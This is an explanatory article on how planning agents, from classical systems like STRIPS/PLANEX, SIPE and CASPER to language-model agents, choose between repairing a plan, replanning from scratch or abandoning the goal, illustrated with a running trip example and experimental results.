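# Plan repair, replanning from scratch and plan stability in classical and language-model agents

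## Plans, disruptions and the three possible responses

An agent that finds partway through that its plan no longer works can respond in three ways. It can repair the plan, changing it so that it works again while reusing the parts that are still valid. It can replan from scratch, discarding the plan and solving the problem again from the current state. Or it can give up the goal. The agent may be a robot, a program that runs a warehouse or a spacecraft, or a language model that books travel for someone.

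The choice is an old topic in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with computing courses of action. It matters because most plans are shared. People approve them, and other people and machines arrange their own work around them. Experiments have produced mixed evidence for the common argument that repair disrupts those others less than replanning does because it changes less of the plan.

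### Actions, plans and causal links

Planning programs describe an action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can carry it out, and its effects, the facts it changes. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt (2004), in *Plan Repair*, illustrate this with a trip to Edinburgh. Checking in for the flight requires a reservation and the traveller's presence at the right desk. Its effects are that the traveller has a boarding pass and no longer has the luggage.

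Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, give the formal version. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action *a* has a cost and two lists: ADD(*a*), the facts it makes true, and DEL(*a*), the facts it makes false. If the preconditions of *a* hold in *s*, carrying out *a* produces the state

(*s* \ DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*),

which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A flight, for instance, deletes "traveller at the home airport" and adds "traveller at the destination airport".

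A plan is an ordered set of actions that is expected to lead from the present state to a goal. Each action must be possible in the state that the earlier ones produce, and the final state must contain every goal fact. A plan with the lowest total cost is optimal.

The word "expected" is needed because classical planning rests on strong assumptions. According to *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023), the planner knows the whole state, every action has a certain outcome, and only the agent's actions change the world. Models that drop these assumptions can plan for mishaps in advance, but they need a lot of computation and still cover only some of what can go wrong. Most work on repair accepts the simple model and deals with surprises when they occur.

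A small trip will serve as the running example. A traveller wants to meet Ana, a colleague from another city, face to face this week, in a third city. The plan has five actions:

1. take flight F1
2. take the airport bus
3. check in at hotel H1
4. reserve a room for 14:00
5. tell Ana to come at 14:00

The hotel lets only its guests reserve meeting rooms, so check-in comes before the reservation. The message to Ana names the room, so it comes last. But Ana has known the itinerary for days and has already bought a train ticket for the 14:00 meeting. The meeting is therefore a commitment, which is something in an agent's plan that another agent or person relies on, such as a time, a resource or a result.

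A chain of causal links holds the five actions together. A causal link joins two actions when one brings about a condition that the other needs. For example, flight F1 puts the traveller at the destination airport, and the traveller must be there to catch the bus. A planner can store this link as a triple of the producing action, the condition and the consuming action. It can use the stored links to work out which actions depend on which, and whether a new action would undo a condition before the consuming action has used it. If the traveller added a side trip between landing and catching the bus, the planner could detect the conflict and move the side trip later.

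Links also show which steps can be done in any order. If the hotel took reservations from anyone by telephone, the traveller could reserve the room before or after the flight, and the plan could leave the order unspecified.

Some planners also record a task hierarchy, which stores the plan as tasks broken down into smaller tasks and finally into actions. The usual technique is hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. The planner takes a task, picks a rule, called a method, for breaking it down, and repeats this until only executable actions remain. Methods have their own preconditions. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) gives the example of a rescue boat with two methods for exploring an island's coast. One covers the full perimeter and applies if the boat has not yet explored it, while the other covers only the remaining stretch.

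For the trip, the top task "meet Ana" might break down into "get to the hotel", "check in" and "set up the meeting". Flight F1 and the bus are part of the first subtask, and the reservation and the message are part of the last. The hierarchy records what each action is for. If the flight fails, a planner can look for another way to get to the hotel without changing the meeting branch.

### Disruptions

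A disruption is a change in the world, a failed action or a changed goal that makes the current plan unworkable or less good. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt's trip example includes one of each: construction work stops the early trains to the airport, the traveller misses the train because of a queue at the ticket counter, or the traveller now needs to reach a particular address and not just Edinburgh. Other agents can also cause disruptions. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) cites military operations and warehouse automation as settings where one agent's actions can remove the preconditions of another's.

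"Or worse" covers plans that would still succeed. A cheaper fare can appear after the traveller has booked, and then the old plan works but is no longer the best one. (Pozanco and colleagues use "plan disruption" for something unrelated, the number of facts that differ between the start and the end of a plan.)

Suppose the airline cancels F1 on the morning of the trip, before the traveller has carried out any of the five actions. Only the flight has become impossible directly, but the other four actions depend on it through causal links. Without the arrival, there can be no bus ride, check-in, reservation or message. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, uses the term "validation footprint" for the actions that need rechecking, which are the broken actions and everything that depends on them, directly or through other actions. If F1 is cancelled, the footprint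 is the whole plan. If the hotel's rooms were full at 14:00 instead, the footprint would be only the reservation and the message.

The footprint is a worst case. Another flight that gets the traveller to the same airport in time restores the missing fact, so the four later actions can stay unchanged.

### Repair, replanning and giving up

The table shows what the first two responses do to the trip.

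| Original plan | Repair | Replanning from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| take flight F1 | take flight F2 | take flight F3, next day |
| take the airport bus | take the airport bus | take the airport train |
| check in at hotel H1 | check in at hotel H1 | check in at hotel H2 |
| reserve a room for 14:00 | reserve a room for 14:00 | reserve a room for 11:00, next day |
| tell Ana to come at 14:00 | tell Ana to come at 14:00 | tell Ana to come at 11:00, next day |

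Van der Krogt and de Weerdt divide repair into removing actions that stand in the way and adding actions until the plan reaches the goal again. Here the traveller removes F1 and adds F2. F2 leaves later the same morning and lands before noon, and Ana's ticket is still valid.

Replanning from scratch gives the planner only the current state and the goal. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues call this "replanning as restart" in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, and in their formal model the old plan places no constraints on the new one. The traveller's goal was to meet Ana this week, and the cheapest trip that achieves it falls on the next day. All five actions change, and Ana's ticket is for the wrong day. The planner could not take the ticket into account because it was not part of the problem.

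Many papers say "replanning" for any revision of a plan, and van der Krogt and de Weerdt treat it as another name for repair. "Repair" and "replanning from scratch" name procedures, regardless of the plan that results. If F2 had been part of the cheapest trip, with everything else unchanged, replanning from scratch would have returned the repaired plan. Conversely, a repair procedure that keeps failing may remove more and more of the old plan until nothing is left, at which point it is planning from scratch.

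The third response is to abandon the goal. The traveller calls off the meeting, and Ana's ticket is wasted here too. Tewari counts handing the problem to a person or breaking the goal down differently as abandonment, and gives this outside option its own value. An agent should take it when neither a repaired plan nor a new one is worth more.

An agent also has options between pursuing its goal unchanged and abandoning it. In the scheme that Rizzo and colleagues use, an agent that has trouble achieving a goal can repair the plan, make a new one, defer the goal while it pursues another, or replace the goal. It drops the goal once the goal has been achieved or cannot be. The traveller could postpone the meeting to next month or settle for a video call.

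In a simulated sea rescue by Rizzo and colleagues, the benefit of changing goals depended on the time available and the roughness of the sea. One version of the agent could interrupt its survey of the coasts to search for survivors whom waves had knocked off the rescue boat, and another could not. With unlimited time and waves on at least a tenth of the grid, the first version saved many more people, though its missions took longer. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two versions saved almost the same share of people, and the first had a small advantage only in rough seas.

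### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as the software developer Willison (2025) puts it in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. The model chooses a tool call, such as a flight search, and the surrounding program executes it and returns the result to the model. The earlier steps of the conversation serve as short-term memory.

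*Trustworthy agents*, a page by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of an agent processing expense receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps (transcribe each photo, extract the amount and the vendor, categorize the expense, submit it), then works through them, adjusting to what it finds. It stops when the job is finished or it needs input from a person.

Such an agent could manage the trip to meet Ana. The cancellation would reach it as text, perhaps an error message from the airline's booking system, and the model's next output would be its response. A request to book F2 would be repair, a fresh search for the cheapest trip would be replanning, and a message asking the traveller what to do would be escalation. Tewari observes that current systems mostly choose a response by convention, for example by replanning after every disturbance or retrying a fixed number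 of times.

The bigger difference from a classical planner is how the plan is represented. A classical planner stores each action's preconditions and effects as data, so it can compute which parts of the plan a cancelled flight threatens. A language-model agent may have only a to-do list in its conversation. Unless someone has written down that the room is booked for 14:00 because of Ana's train, the model has to infer that connection or it will miss it.

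### Reasons for and against keeping the old plan

Keeping the old plan may save computation. In the example, repair only has to find a flight that lands in time, while replanning from scratch has to choose the flight, transfer, hotel and meeting time together. With ten options for each, a planner that tried every combination would check 10,000 combinations, compared with ten flights for the repair. Real planners search more cleverly, so the saving is not guaranteed. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) found repair more efficient in their experiments, but Babli and colleagues note that in the worst case modifying a plan is no more efficient than making a new one.

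A second reason is that somebody may have to check the new plan. Talamadupula and colleagues call the effort of comparing an old plan with its replacement "reverification complexity". In their example, any change to a planetary rover's plan has to satisfy mission controllers on Earth and pass mechanical and electrical checks on board. If the traveller's employer approves trips line by line, it has to read one new line after a repair and five after replanning.

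Other people and machines may also rely on the plan, as Ana does. Talamadupula and colleagues describe a similar trip, from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas, where a friend has arranged to meet the traveller at the airport. They use "commitment" more broadly than the definition above, to include a non-refundable fare and an arrival deadline. Similarly, one rover may rely on another to send its experimental results back to base. The friend in Las Vegas relies on the meeting, not the list of actions, so a new plan can look much like the old one and still break the commitment.

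But repairing an old plan can give a worse result than making a new one, because repair keeps choices that made sense before the disruption. The traveller may have picked H1 because F1 was cheap that day, and now pays for H1 plus a last-minute seat on F2, when the whole trip would cost less tomorrow. Tewari calls this shortfall the quality gap and assumes that it grows with the damage to the plan. Sometimes little of the old plan is worth saving. Talamadupula and colleagues argue that when a rover detects a rock in its path and has to react at once, a completely new route works better than an attempt to salvage the old one. The size of the gap depends on what one counts. The next-day trip is better on fares and hotel bills alone, but F2 may well be worth its price if Ana's ticket and her lost day count too.

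## How an agent notices that its plan no longer works

An agent has to notice that something is wrong before it can repair its plan, replace it or give up. Execution monitoring means checking, while the plan is being carried out, whether it can still succeed. An agent could instead make a new plan after every action, but this took far too long for early robots. STRIPS, the planning program of a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, needed more than twelve minutes to find a seven-action plan for pushing three boxes together. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a second program, PLANEX, which monitors the plan's execution and calls STRIPS again only when no part of the plan is usable.

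### PLANEX and the triangle table

PLANEX stores a plan in a triangle table. For the trip to meet Ana, the table could look like this:

| Needed for | True at the start | From 1 (flight) | From 2 (bus) | From 3 (check-in) | From 4 (reservation) | From 5 (message) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. take flight F1 | at home airport; F1 operating | | | | | |
| 2. take the airport bus | bus running | at destination airport | | | | |
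| 3. check in at hotel H1 | hotel booking valid | | at H1 | | | |
| 4. reserve a room for 14:00 | room free at 14:00 | | | guest of H1 | | |
| 5. tell Ana to come at 14:00 | | | | | room reserved | |
| 6. goal | | | at H1 | | room reserved | Ana informed |

Each row lists the facts that an action needs, and the columns show where those facts come from. Every entry to the right of the "start" column is a causal link. (The original format also lists facts that no later action uses.)

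To check whether the plan would work from action 3 onwards, the traveller looks at row 3 and all the rows below it, but only in the columns for the start, the flight and the bus. Fikes and colleagues call this rectangle a kernel. Kernel 3 contains three different facts: the hotel booking is valid, the traveller is at H1, and a room is free at 14:00. If all three hold, the traveller can check in. Checking in makes the traveller a guest, which is the only other thing the reservation needs, and the reservation makes the message possible. The traveller doesn't need to check the facts outside the rectangle because the remaining actions will produce them.

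PLANEX searches for the latest point from which the plan can continue. It starts with the goal row and works backwards until it finds a kernel whose facts all hold. Then it executes the corresponding action, checks the result and searches again. If nothing unexpected happens, it executes the actions in order.

If a friend picks the traveller up at the airport and drives to the hotel, kernel 3 holds and PLANEX skips the bus. If the bus breaks down and the passengers end up back at the airport, kernel 2 holds and the traveller takes the next bus. If the airline cancels F1, no kernel holds and PLANEX calls STRIPS.

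The search is quick because the kernels overlap. "Room free at 14:00" belongs to kernels 1 to 4, so if the last free room is taken, one check rules out all four. Searching backwards also corrects some of the planner's mistakes. STRIPS occasionally produced plans in which one action was followed by another that undid it, and PLANEX skipped both.

PLANEX could make small repairs itself, because its tables contained variables in place of many names. If the first row of the trip's table was "take flight *f*", with the condition that *f* lands in time, PLANEX could replace the cancelled F1 with F2 and carry on. In an example from Fikes and colleagues, the robot finds a door locked and reaches the target room through a different one. They add that when PLANEX did have to call STRIPS, a few extra actions were usually enough to get back to the old plan.

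### Is the plan still possible, and is it still the best?

The simplest monitor checks only the preconditions of the next action. Suppose the hotel's last room for 14:00 is taken while the traveller is waiting at the airport for the bus. The bus is running, so this monitor detects no problem, and the traveller learns about the room at the hotel desk. A monitor that checks the whole remaining plan detects the problem while the traveller is at the airport, when there may still be time to reach Ana before her train leaves.

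Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, generalized the second kind of check using an operation called regression. Regressing a fact through an action means working out what must be true before the action for the fact to be true afterwards. If the action adds the fact, nothing has to be true beforehand; if it deletes the fact, the fact cannot hold afterwards; otherwise, the fact must already hold. The method starts from the goal and regresses through the remaining actions in reverse order, adding each action's preconditions. The result is the condition under which the rest of the plan works, and for the trip it is the same as the kernel. Fritz and McIlraith proved that, if the action descriptions are correct, a monitor of this kind executes an action only if the plan from there on is valid, and always picks the latest such action. Since regression requires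 only those descriptions, the method works with any planner, whereas earlier systems computed their conditions as part of one particular planning algorithm.

But this check misses a cheaper fare, because the fare changes no fact in the triangle table. Agents commonly either replanned after every surprise or ignored surprises that left the plan valid. Both are bad choices in robot football, the example Fritz and McIlraith had in mind, where a robot observes the field about ten times a second and rarely finds quite what it predicted.

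Their monitor reuses work that the planner has already done. The planner uses A\* search, a standard method that develops many partial plans side by side. It always extends the plan with the lowest estimated total cost, which is the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. The search stops when the plan with the lowest estimate reaches the goal. The unfinished plans are still in memory at that point. The finished plan is optimal because none of them has a lower estimate, and the monitor has to track whether that stays true.

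For each step of the plan, the program stores the condition for success, a formula for the plan's cost, and the preconditions and cost formula of every alternative. It uses regression to express all of these in terms of the current state. It includes alternatives that were impossible when the planner considered them, because an unexpected change can make them possible. During execution, the monitor identifies which facts differ from the prediction and recalculates only the formulas that contain them. It calls for a new plan if the current one has become invalid or if a feasible alternative now has a lower estimated cost.

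Fritz and McIlraith give the example of an agent that drives to a market, buys the goods on order and takes them to a depot. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the driving costs 10 for market 1 and 20 for market 2, and that each item costs 3 at market 1 and 2 at market 2. For *r* items, the plan to use market 1 costs 10 + 3*r* and the plan to use market 2 costs 20 + 2*r*. With five items, the agent chooses market 1 because it costs 25 and market 2 costs 30. A price change at a market the planner never considered affects neither formula, so the monitor does nothing. If the order grows to twelve items, the monitor recalculates both costs, finds that market 1 now costs 46 and market 2 costs 44, and triggers replanning.

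Some of these alarms are false. An alternative plan's cost is partly an optimistic estimate, so an alternative that seems to have a lower cost than the current plan may have a higher one once the planner completes it, or may never reach the goal. The planner can find out only by developing the alternative further.

Fritz and McIlraith tested the monitor on 2,574 cases from nine purchasing problems of this sort. In each case, they solved the problem and then changed the state, for example by multiplying a number by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The monitor confirmed that the plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases and found it invalid in 105. In the other 684, it called for replanning because an alternative looked better, but the old plan was still optimal in 340 of those. The monitor was on average 209 times as fast as replanning from scratch and was slower in only 8 cases. In a second domain,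 it was about 140 times as fast. These disturbances were artificial, though. An agent also still has to replan after an alarm, so monitoring helps most where unexpected changes are usually irrelevant to the plan.

The world can also change while the agent is still planning. In *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2009), Fritz and McIlraith apply the same relevance test to the unfinished search. If planning takes ten seconds and updating the search takes eight, fewer things should change during the update than during the planning, so the next update should be shorter, and so on until the planner catches up. Replanning from scratch may never catch up, because it takes about as long after a small change as after a large one. In one simulated air-travel problem, a randomly chosen quantity changed by up to 40% five times in the time planning normally took. The planner found an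 up-to-date optimal plan in every run if it dealt with each change immediately, but in only 43% of runs if it finished the old search first. On a harder problem from the same domain, the figures were 26% and 6%.

### How often to reconsider

These monitors check whether a particular change matters. Without such a test, an agent has to reconsider the whole matter to find out, and its designer must decide how often it should do so. Researchers have studied this mainly in belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which have beliefs about the world, commit to certain goals and plan how to achieve them. The design builds on Michael Bratman's philosophy of action, as Cariani notes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*.

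*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The experiments used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid world designed to let researchers vary an agent and its surroundings separately (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990, *Introducing the Tileworld*). An agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the agent could observe and how reliably its actions worked.

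In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) tested bold and cautious agents in a similar world. Holes appear and disappear on a grid 20 squares wide, and the agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. The agent can see the whole grid, and its moves always work. They varied the speed of the world relative to the agent from 1 to 80, and planning time from zero to four steps. They ran each trial for 15,000 steps and measured the agent's score as a share of the highest possible score.

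When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds and the cautious one did better once the speed passed about 28. The bold agent's advantage is a little surprising, since the cautious agent lost no time by planning. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it fits the intuition that one should stick to a plan when little is likely to change. When a plan took four steps to make, the cautious agent's performance suffered most because it replanned after every move.

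Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that chooses for itself when to reconsider. They took the principle from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat thinking as one more action with a value of its own:

value of thinking = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time it takes.

The agent thinks if this is worth more than acting at once. In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge replaced the calculation with a rule of thumb. The agent keeps going if

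distance to the target hole < average distance to a square ÷ expected number of new holes since it last reconsidered.

If the average distance is 10 and two new holes have probably appeared, the agent keeps heading for a hole 3 squares away but reconsiders if the hole is 8 squares away.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both the bold and cautious agents, however fast the world changed. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered more often as planning became slower, even though the cautious agent did badly under those conditions. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more can change while a slow planner is working. However, the adaptive agent had some help, because the experimenters told it how fast holes appeared and kept that rate fixed.

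Language-model agents raise the same question, and the answers so far conflict. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, write a new plan at every step, at longer intervals or never. An intermediate frequency worked best in both a maze-like search task and Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. They say that replanning, besides taking text and time, can make an agent unstable, because an agent that keeps getting poor new plans may backtrack or switch back and forth between subgoals. But in *PilotRL* (2025), a smaller Llama model did best on instruction-following tasks in a grid world when it updated its plan at every step. Its success rate dropped by about 15% when it updated only every five steps. The developers had trained that model to update at every step, so the comparison is weak evidence about how other agents would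 do with longer intervals.

A monitor may also seem effective simply because it makes the agent replan more often. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, using a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block into position. The robot completed an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 16.8 when it replanned every fourth step. Adding more rounds of search at every fourth step closed the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues then tried four rules that triggered replanning on a warning sign, such as a gap between the predicted and observed positions. At the settings they had chosen in advance, no rule clearly beat replanning equally often at random moments. Some rules beat random timing at more sensitive settings, but none was clearly better than a schedule taken from a different task. Most of the benefit therefore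 seems to have come from replanning early in each attempt, and little from recognising trouble in the current task. This is a reason to be careful with claims about looser warning signs, though it is not evidence against triangle tables, which test the exact facts a plan needs.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the agent must have |
|---|---|
| Checking the next action | That action's preconditions and a way to observe them |
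| Checking the remaining plan | The stored plan, with preconditions and effects for every remaining action |
| Checking whether the plan is still the best | All of that, plus action costs and the rivals left over from the planner's search |
| Reconsidering at fixed intervals | A planner fast enough for the chosen interval |
| Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive rule | An estimate of how fast the world changes and of what reconsidering would gain |

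The first three methods also depend on reliable sensing. Fritz and McIlraith assume that another part of the system supplies an estimate of the actual state. If the hotel's website wrongly shows a free room, the monitor will miss the failure, and if it wrongly shows none, the traveller will change a plan that still works. But the agent only has to check the stored conditions, so a traveller waiting for the bus should check the bus, the hotel booking and the meeting room, and can ignore the weather back home. Without such conditions, a language-model agent has to judge from the text its tools return whether a step has failed.

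Even a perfect sensor helps only with facts written into the plan. The triangle table does not include Ana's train, so if the railway cancels it, the kernels still hold and PLANEX would send the traveller to an empty meeting room.

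## Systems that interleave planning and execution

In continual planning, a system keeps planning during execution. desJardins, Durfee and colleagues (1999) define such a system in *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning* as one that alternates between planning and acting, allows for uncertainty about the present and future state, and replans when the situation changes or an action fails. In distributed continual planning, several programs and human planners work on the solution together. They argued that planning programs would need these abilities to succeed in complex, changing environments.

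### Repairing the plan between two actions

SIPE, a planner from the institute that had built STRIPS, had some of these abilities by the mid-1980s. Its plans contain a task hierarchy and causal links. In *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1985), the working cycle starts when a person types in which actions the robot has carried out and what has unexpectedly changed. SIPE assumes that the last action worked as planned and adds an imaginary "Mother Nature" action after it to account for the unexpected changes. It also deduces what follows from those changes. For example, if block D has appeared on top of block R2, SIPE deduces that R2 is no longer clear.

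The program then searches the rest of the plan for six kinds of problem. For each one, it applies a repair action, usually one that inserts a new goal. The ordinary planner solves these goals, checks that the solutions fit the rest of the plan, and returns the plan for execution.

| Problem | Example from the trip | SIPE's response |
|---|---|---|
| The last action did not achieve its purpose | The bus stops short of the hotel | Add the missing result as a goal (REDO) |
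| A fact that had to stay true has become false | Someone takes the chosen meeting room | Use another room (REINSTANTIATE) or, failing that, try to free the first one (RETRY) |
| An action involves something that is now unknown | The bus has moved to an unknown stop | Test whether the stop is known before acting (INSERT-CONDITIONAL) |
| A fact that the plan counts on later will be false | The hotel desk will be closed on arrival | Make the fact a goal (RETRY) |
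| The reason for choosing a method no longer holds | The traveller chose the bus because no trains were running, and now they are | Try REINSTANTIATE, then remove the bus steps and plan that part again (POP-REDO) |
| Parallel steps have not all left the results they should | The room is reserved, but the projector reservation has lapsed | Make each missing result a goal (INSERT-PARALLEL) |

A seventh action, INSERT, is a subroutine that puts new steps in the right place. The eighth, POP-REMOVE, shortens the plan when good luck makes a step unnecessary. For example, it can delete the bus ride if a friend drives the traveller to the hotel.

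The fifth problem differs from the others because the old plan may still work. In Wilkins's example, John plans to take a taxi to the airport because his car is broken. If the car turns out to be working, SIPE removes every step from finding the telephone book onwards and restores the goal "John at the airport". The planner can then have John drive.

REINSTANTIATE, which replaces an object chosen in the plan with another, changes the least. In one test, SIPE had to put any blue block on any red one and had chosen the red block R2. When the tester reported that block D was now on R2, SIPE switched to R1 and left the rest of the plan unchanged. When the tester ruled out R1, SIPE added a step to put D back on the table. To keep the search small, SIPE replaces only one object at a time and accepts the substitute only if it causes no new problems later in the plan.

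Wilkins argued that this was more useful than PLANEX's method of restarting the old plan from a suitable point, because a detailed plan can rarely be reused unchanged. For example, if a robot drops a block that it was supposed to fetch from a particular place, the old steps work only if the block lands back in that place.

SIPE depends on correct information about what has changed, and turning camera images into facts was an unsolved problem. It also has no check against repeatedly applying the same failed repair. Wilkins expected a general-purpose replanner to perform modestly without domain-specific knowledge, and noted that after a drastic change one can always solve the original problem from scratch.

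O-Plan, a planner from the University of Edinburgh, used such knowledge in the form of ready-made repairs. *Repairing Plans On-the-fly*, by Drabble, Dalton and Tate, demonstrated it on a simulated evacuation of a fictional island. If a truck's engine failed, O-Plan could send a repair crew to tow the truck to the airport with the evacuees. If time was short, it sent a helicopter or another truck instead. When an action failed to produce an effect, O-Plan first checked whether any later action needed it, and ignored the failure if none did. An earlier system built on the same ideas helped engineers plan the assembly of equipment for the Ariane 4 rocket. The engineers made the repairs themselves, and the system supplied information such as alternatives and constraints they could relax.

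### Execution as one more way to improve a plan

SIPE has separate modules for monitoring, repair and planning. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel (1988), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring*, combine all three in a single loop. Their program, IPEM, keeps a list of flaws in the current plan and possible fixes for them. One flaw is a precondition that nothing in the plan supplies, and the fix is to link it to an existing action or add a new one. Another is a task that IPEM has not broken down into actions. An action that is ready but not yet executed also counts as a flaw, and the fix is to execute it.

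At each turn, IPEM takes in any changes to its description of the world, picks a flaw and applies a fix. In the tests, it dealt first with links that no longer matched the world, then with conflicts between actions, missing preconditions and unexpanded tasks, and it executed actions last. An action is ready to execute if the current state supplies all its preconditions, nothing unexecuted has to come before it, and it conflicts with no other part of the plan.

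Suppose the airline cancels F1. The causal link from the fact "F1 operating" to the action of taking the flight loses its support, so IPEM cuts it. The choice of flight is then open again, and IPEM can link the action to "F2 operating" instead. If a friend drives the traveller to the hotel, IPEM links the check-in directly to the current state. The bus ride then has no effect that another action needs, which is another flaw, so IPEM deletes it. IPEM thus makes these repairs with two or three small, general fixes, where SIPE uses more specialised repair actions.

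In a demonstration, IPEM had to stack blocks while a baby kept moving them. It revised the plan twice because of the baby and a third time when its own robot arm bumped into a block. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel warn that its ability to replan is "seriously limited by its locality". IPEM corrects individual flaws without reconsidering the whole plan. It can take back a planning decision that leads nowhere, but not an action it has executed. If it runs out of options after executing an action, it can return to an earlier decision or discard the plan and start afresh. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel found starting afresh more appealing because it is simpler.

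### Keeping a schedule up to date

A spacecraft's plan can become unworkable even when every action succeeds, because activities take too long or use too much of some resource. Chien, Knight and colleagues (2000) observe in *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* that most planning research had treated planning as a batch job, in which a program receives goals and an initial state, produces a plan and stops. CASPER, their system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, instead keeps one plan and modifies it throughout execution.

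*Software for Continuous Replanning During Execution*, from Tech Briefs, describes a program that replans in cycles. In each cycle, the program updates the goals and the current state with any changes, works out how these affect the rest of the plan to find conflicts, and repairs the plan until no conflicts remain. A cycle can start after an unexpected event or because time has passed, and the intervals between cycles can be much shorter than in batch planning.

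For example, a spacecraft with 100 units of memory might plan to store three pictures of 30 units each and then send them to Earth (the numbers are invented). The first picture turns out to need 45 units. That picture is fine, and the preconditions for taking the second still hold, but the projected total is now 105 units, so the third will not fit. CASPER detects this conflict two pictures in advance, while it can still transmit earlier or drop a picture.

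Keeping a complete plan also guards against short-sighted decisions. A spacecraft that only reacted to the latest event could use up its resources on minor tasks and have none left for important ones. Chien, Knight and colleagues therefore argue in *Using Iterative Repair to Increase the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* that a spacecraft has to plan well ahead as well as respond quickly.

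### Leaving part of the plan for later

Sometimes an agent cannot finish its plan because it doesn't know enough. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel give the example of a dinner with Sandy, whose tastes the agent doesn't know. The food determines the restaurant, the clothes and whether to make a reservation. Planning for every possible dish would be mostly wasted effort, and serving the wrong dish and then replanning could harm the friendship. IPEM plans to ask Sandy and postpones every decision that depends on the answer. The only flaw it can then fix is that the question hasn't been asked, so it asks. Once it knows that Sandy likes fondue, it plans the rest.

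Brenner and Nebel (2009) turned this idea into a general method in *Continual planning and acting in dynamic multiagent environments*. Their example is a robot that has to visit every room of an apartment without knowing which doors are open. The number of branches a plan needs to cover every combination of open and closed doors can grow exponentially with the number of doors.

Brenner and Nebel add actions called assertions, which stand in for unfinished parts of the plan. An assertion has preconditions and effects like any other action, but the agent never executes it. Some of its preconditions are "replanning conditions", which typically require the agent to know something. For example, moving to the next room requires an open door, but the corresponding assertion requires only that the robot knows whether the door is open. The planner therefore has to include a step in which the robot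 looks at the door.

The trip could work in the same way if the traveller didn't know which transport would be running from the airport. The plan would be to take the flight, read the departure board, "get to the hotel" and check in. "Get to the hotel" is an assertion, and knowing what is running is its replanning condition. Reading the board makes the condition true, which makes the plan invalid by Brenner and Nebel's definition. The planner then has to replace the assertion with real actions, such as a bus ride.

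At the start of each cycle, the agent checks whether its plan is still valid and whether it can now replace an assertion in the plan. If it has to replan, it removes the actions that depend on conditions it can no longer achieve, keeps the rest, and has a classical planner fill in what is missing. Then it executes one action and compares what it perceives with what it expected. Brenner and Nebel say that an agent can simply replan from scratch if stability doesn't matter. Their method keeps the usable part of the old plan because, when agents have agreed on a plan, a change by one can force the others to revise theirs.

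The experiments tested the method in a simulated grid where 2 to 10 agents had to reach their own goal squares without colliding. They varied how far an agent could see and how long it remembered what it had seen. The table shows the percentage of successful runs on a 10 × 10 grid.

| Range of vision | No memory | Memory of 5 cycles | Permanent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37 | 62 | 54 |
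| 2 squares | 84 | 88 | 83 |
| 5 squares | 96 | 99 | 90 |

Agents that could see 5 squares and remembered what they saw for 5 cycles did almost as well as agents that saw the whole grid. The agents that saw the whole grid succeeded every time, but only because Brenner and Nebel had left out the scenarios in which those agents failed. A short memory worked better than a permanent one at every range of vision. An agent can use an assertion only while the relevant fact is unknown, so if it remembers that a square was blocked, it will not plan to look again, even if the other agent moved away long ago.

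Agents with full vision saw every disturbance at once and replanned almost as often as those with limited vision.

### A new plan at every surprise

All these systems need extra mechanisms to keep parts of the old plan. The simplest alternative is to make a plan, follow it until something unexpected happens, and then make a new one. FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) does this for problems in which actions have several possible outcomes with known probabilities.

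FF-Replan turns a probabilistic planning task into a classical one by removing the probabilities. One version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The other makes every possible outcome a separate action, so the planner can in effect choose which outcome occurs. FF, a fast classical planner, finds a plan, and the agent follows it. If the agent reaches a state that no earlier plan covers, FF plans again from there without reusing any of its previous work.

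The version that assumes each action's most likely outcome won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, beating planners that took the probabilities into account. Each planner had 15 minutes for 30 attempts at each problem. Yoon and colleagues later ran the other version on the same problems. The table gives the number of successful attempts on four of them.

| Problem | Most likely outcomes | All outcomes | Best other planner |
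|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering boxes, with a small chance of driving to the wrong city | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Travelling, where each step usually takes many tries | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving with a risk of flat tyres, on a route with or without spares | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Stacking blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |

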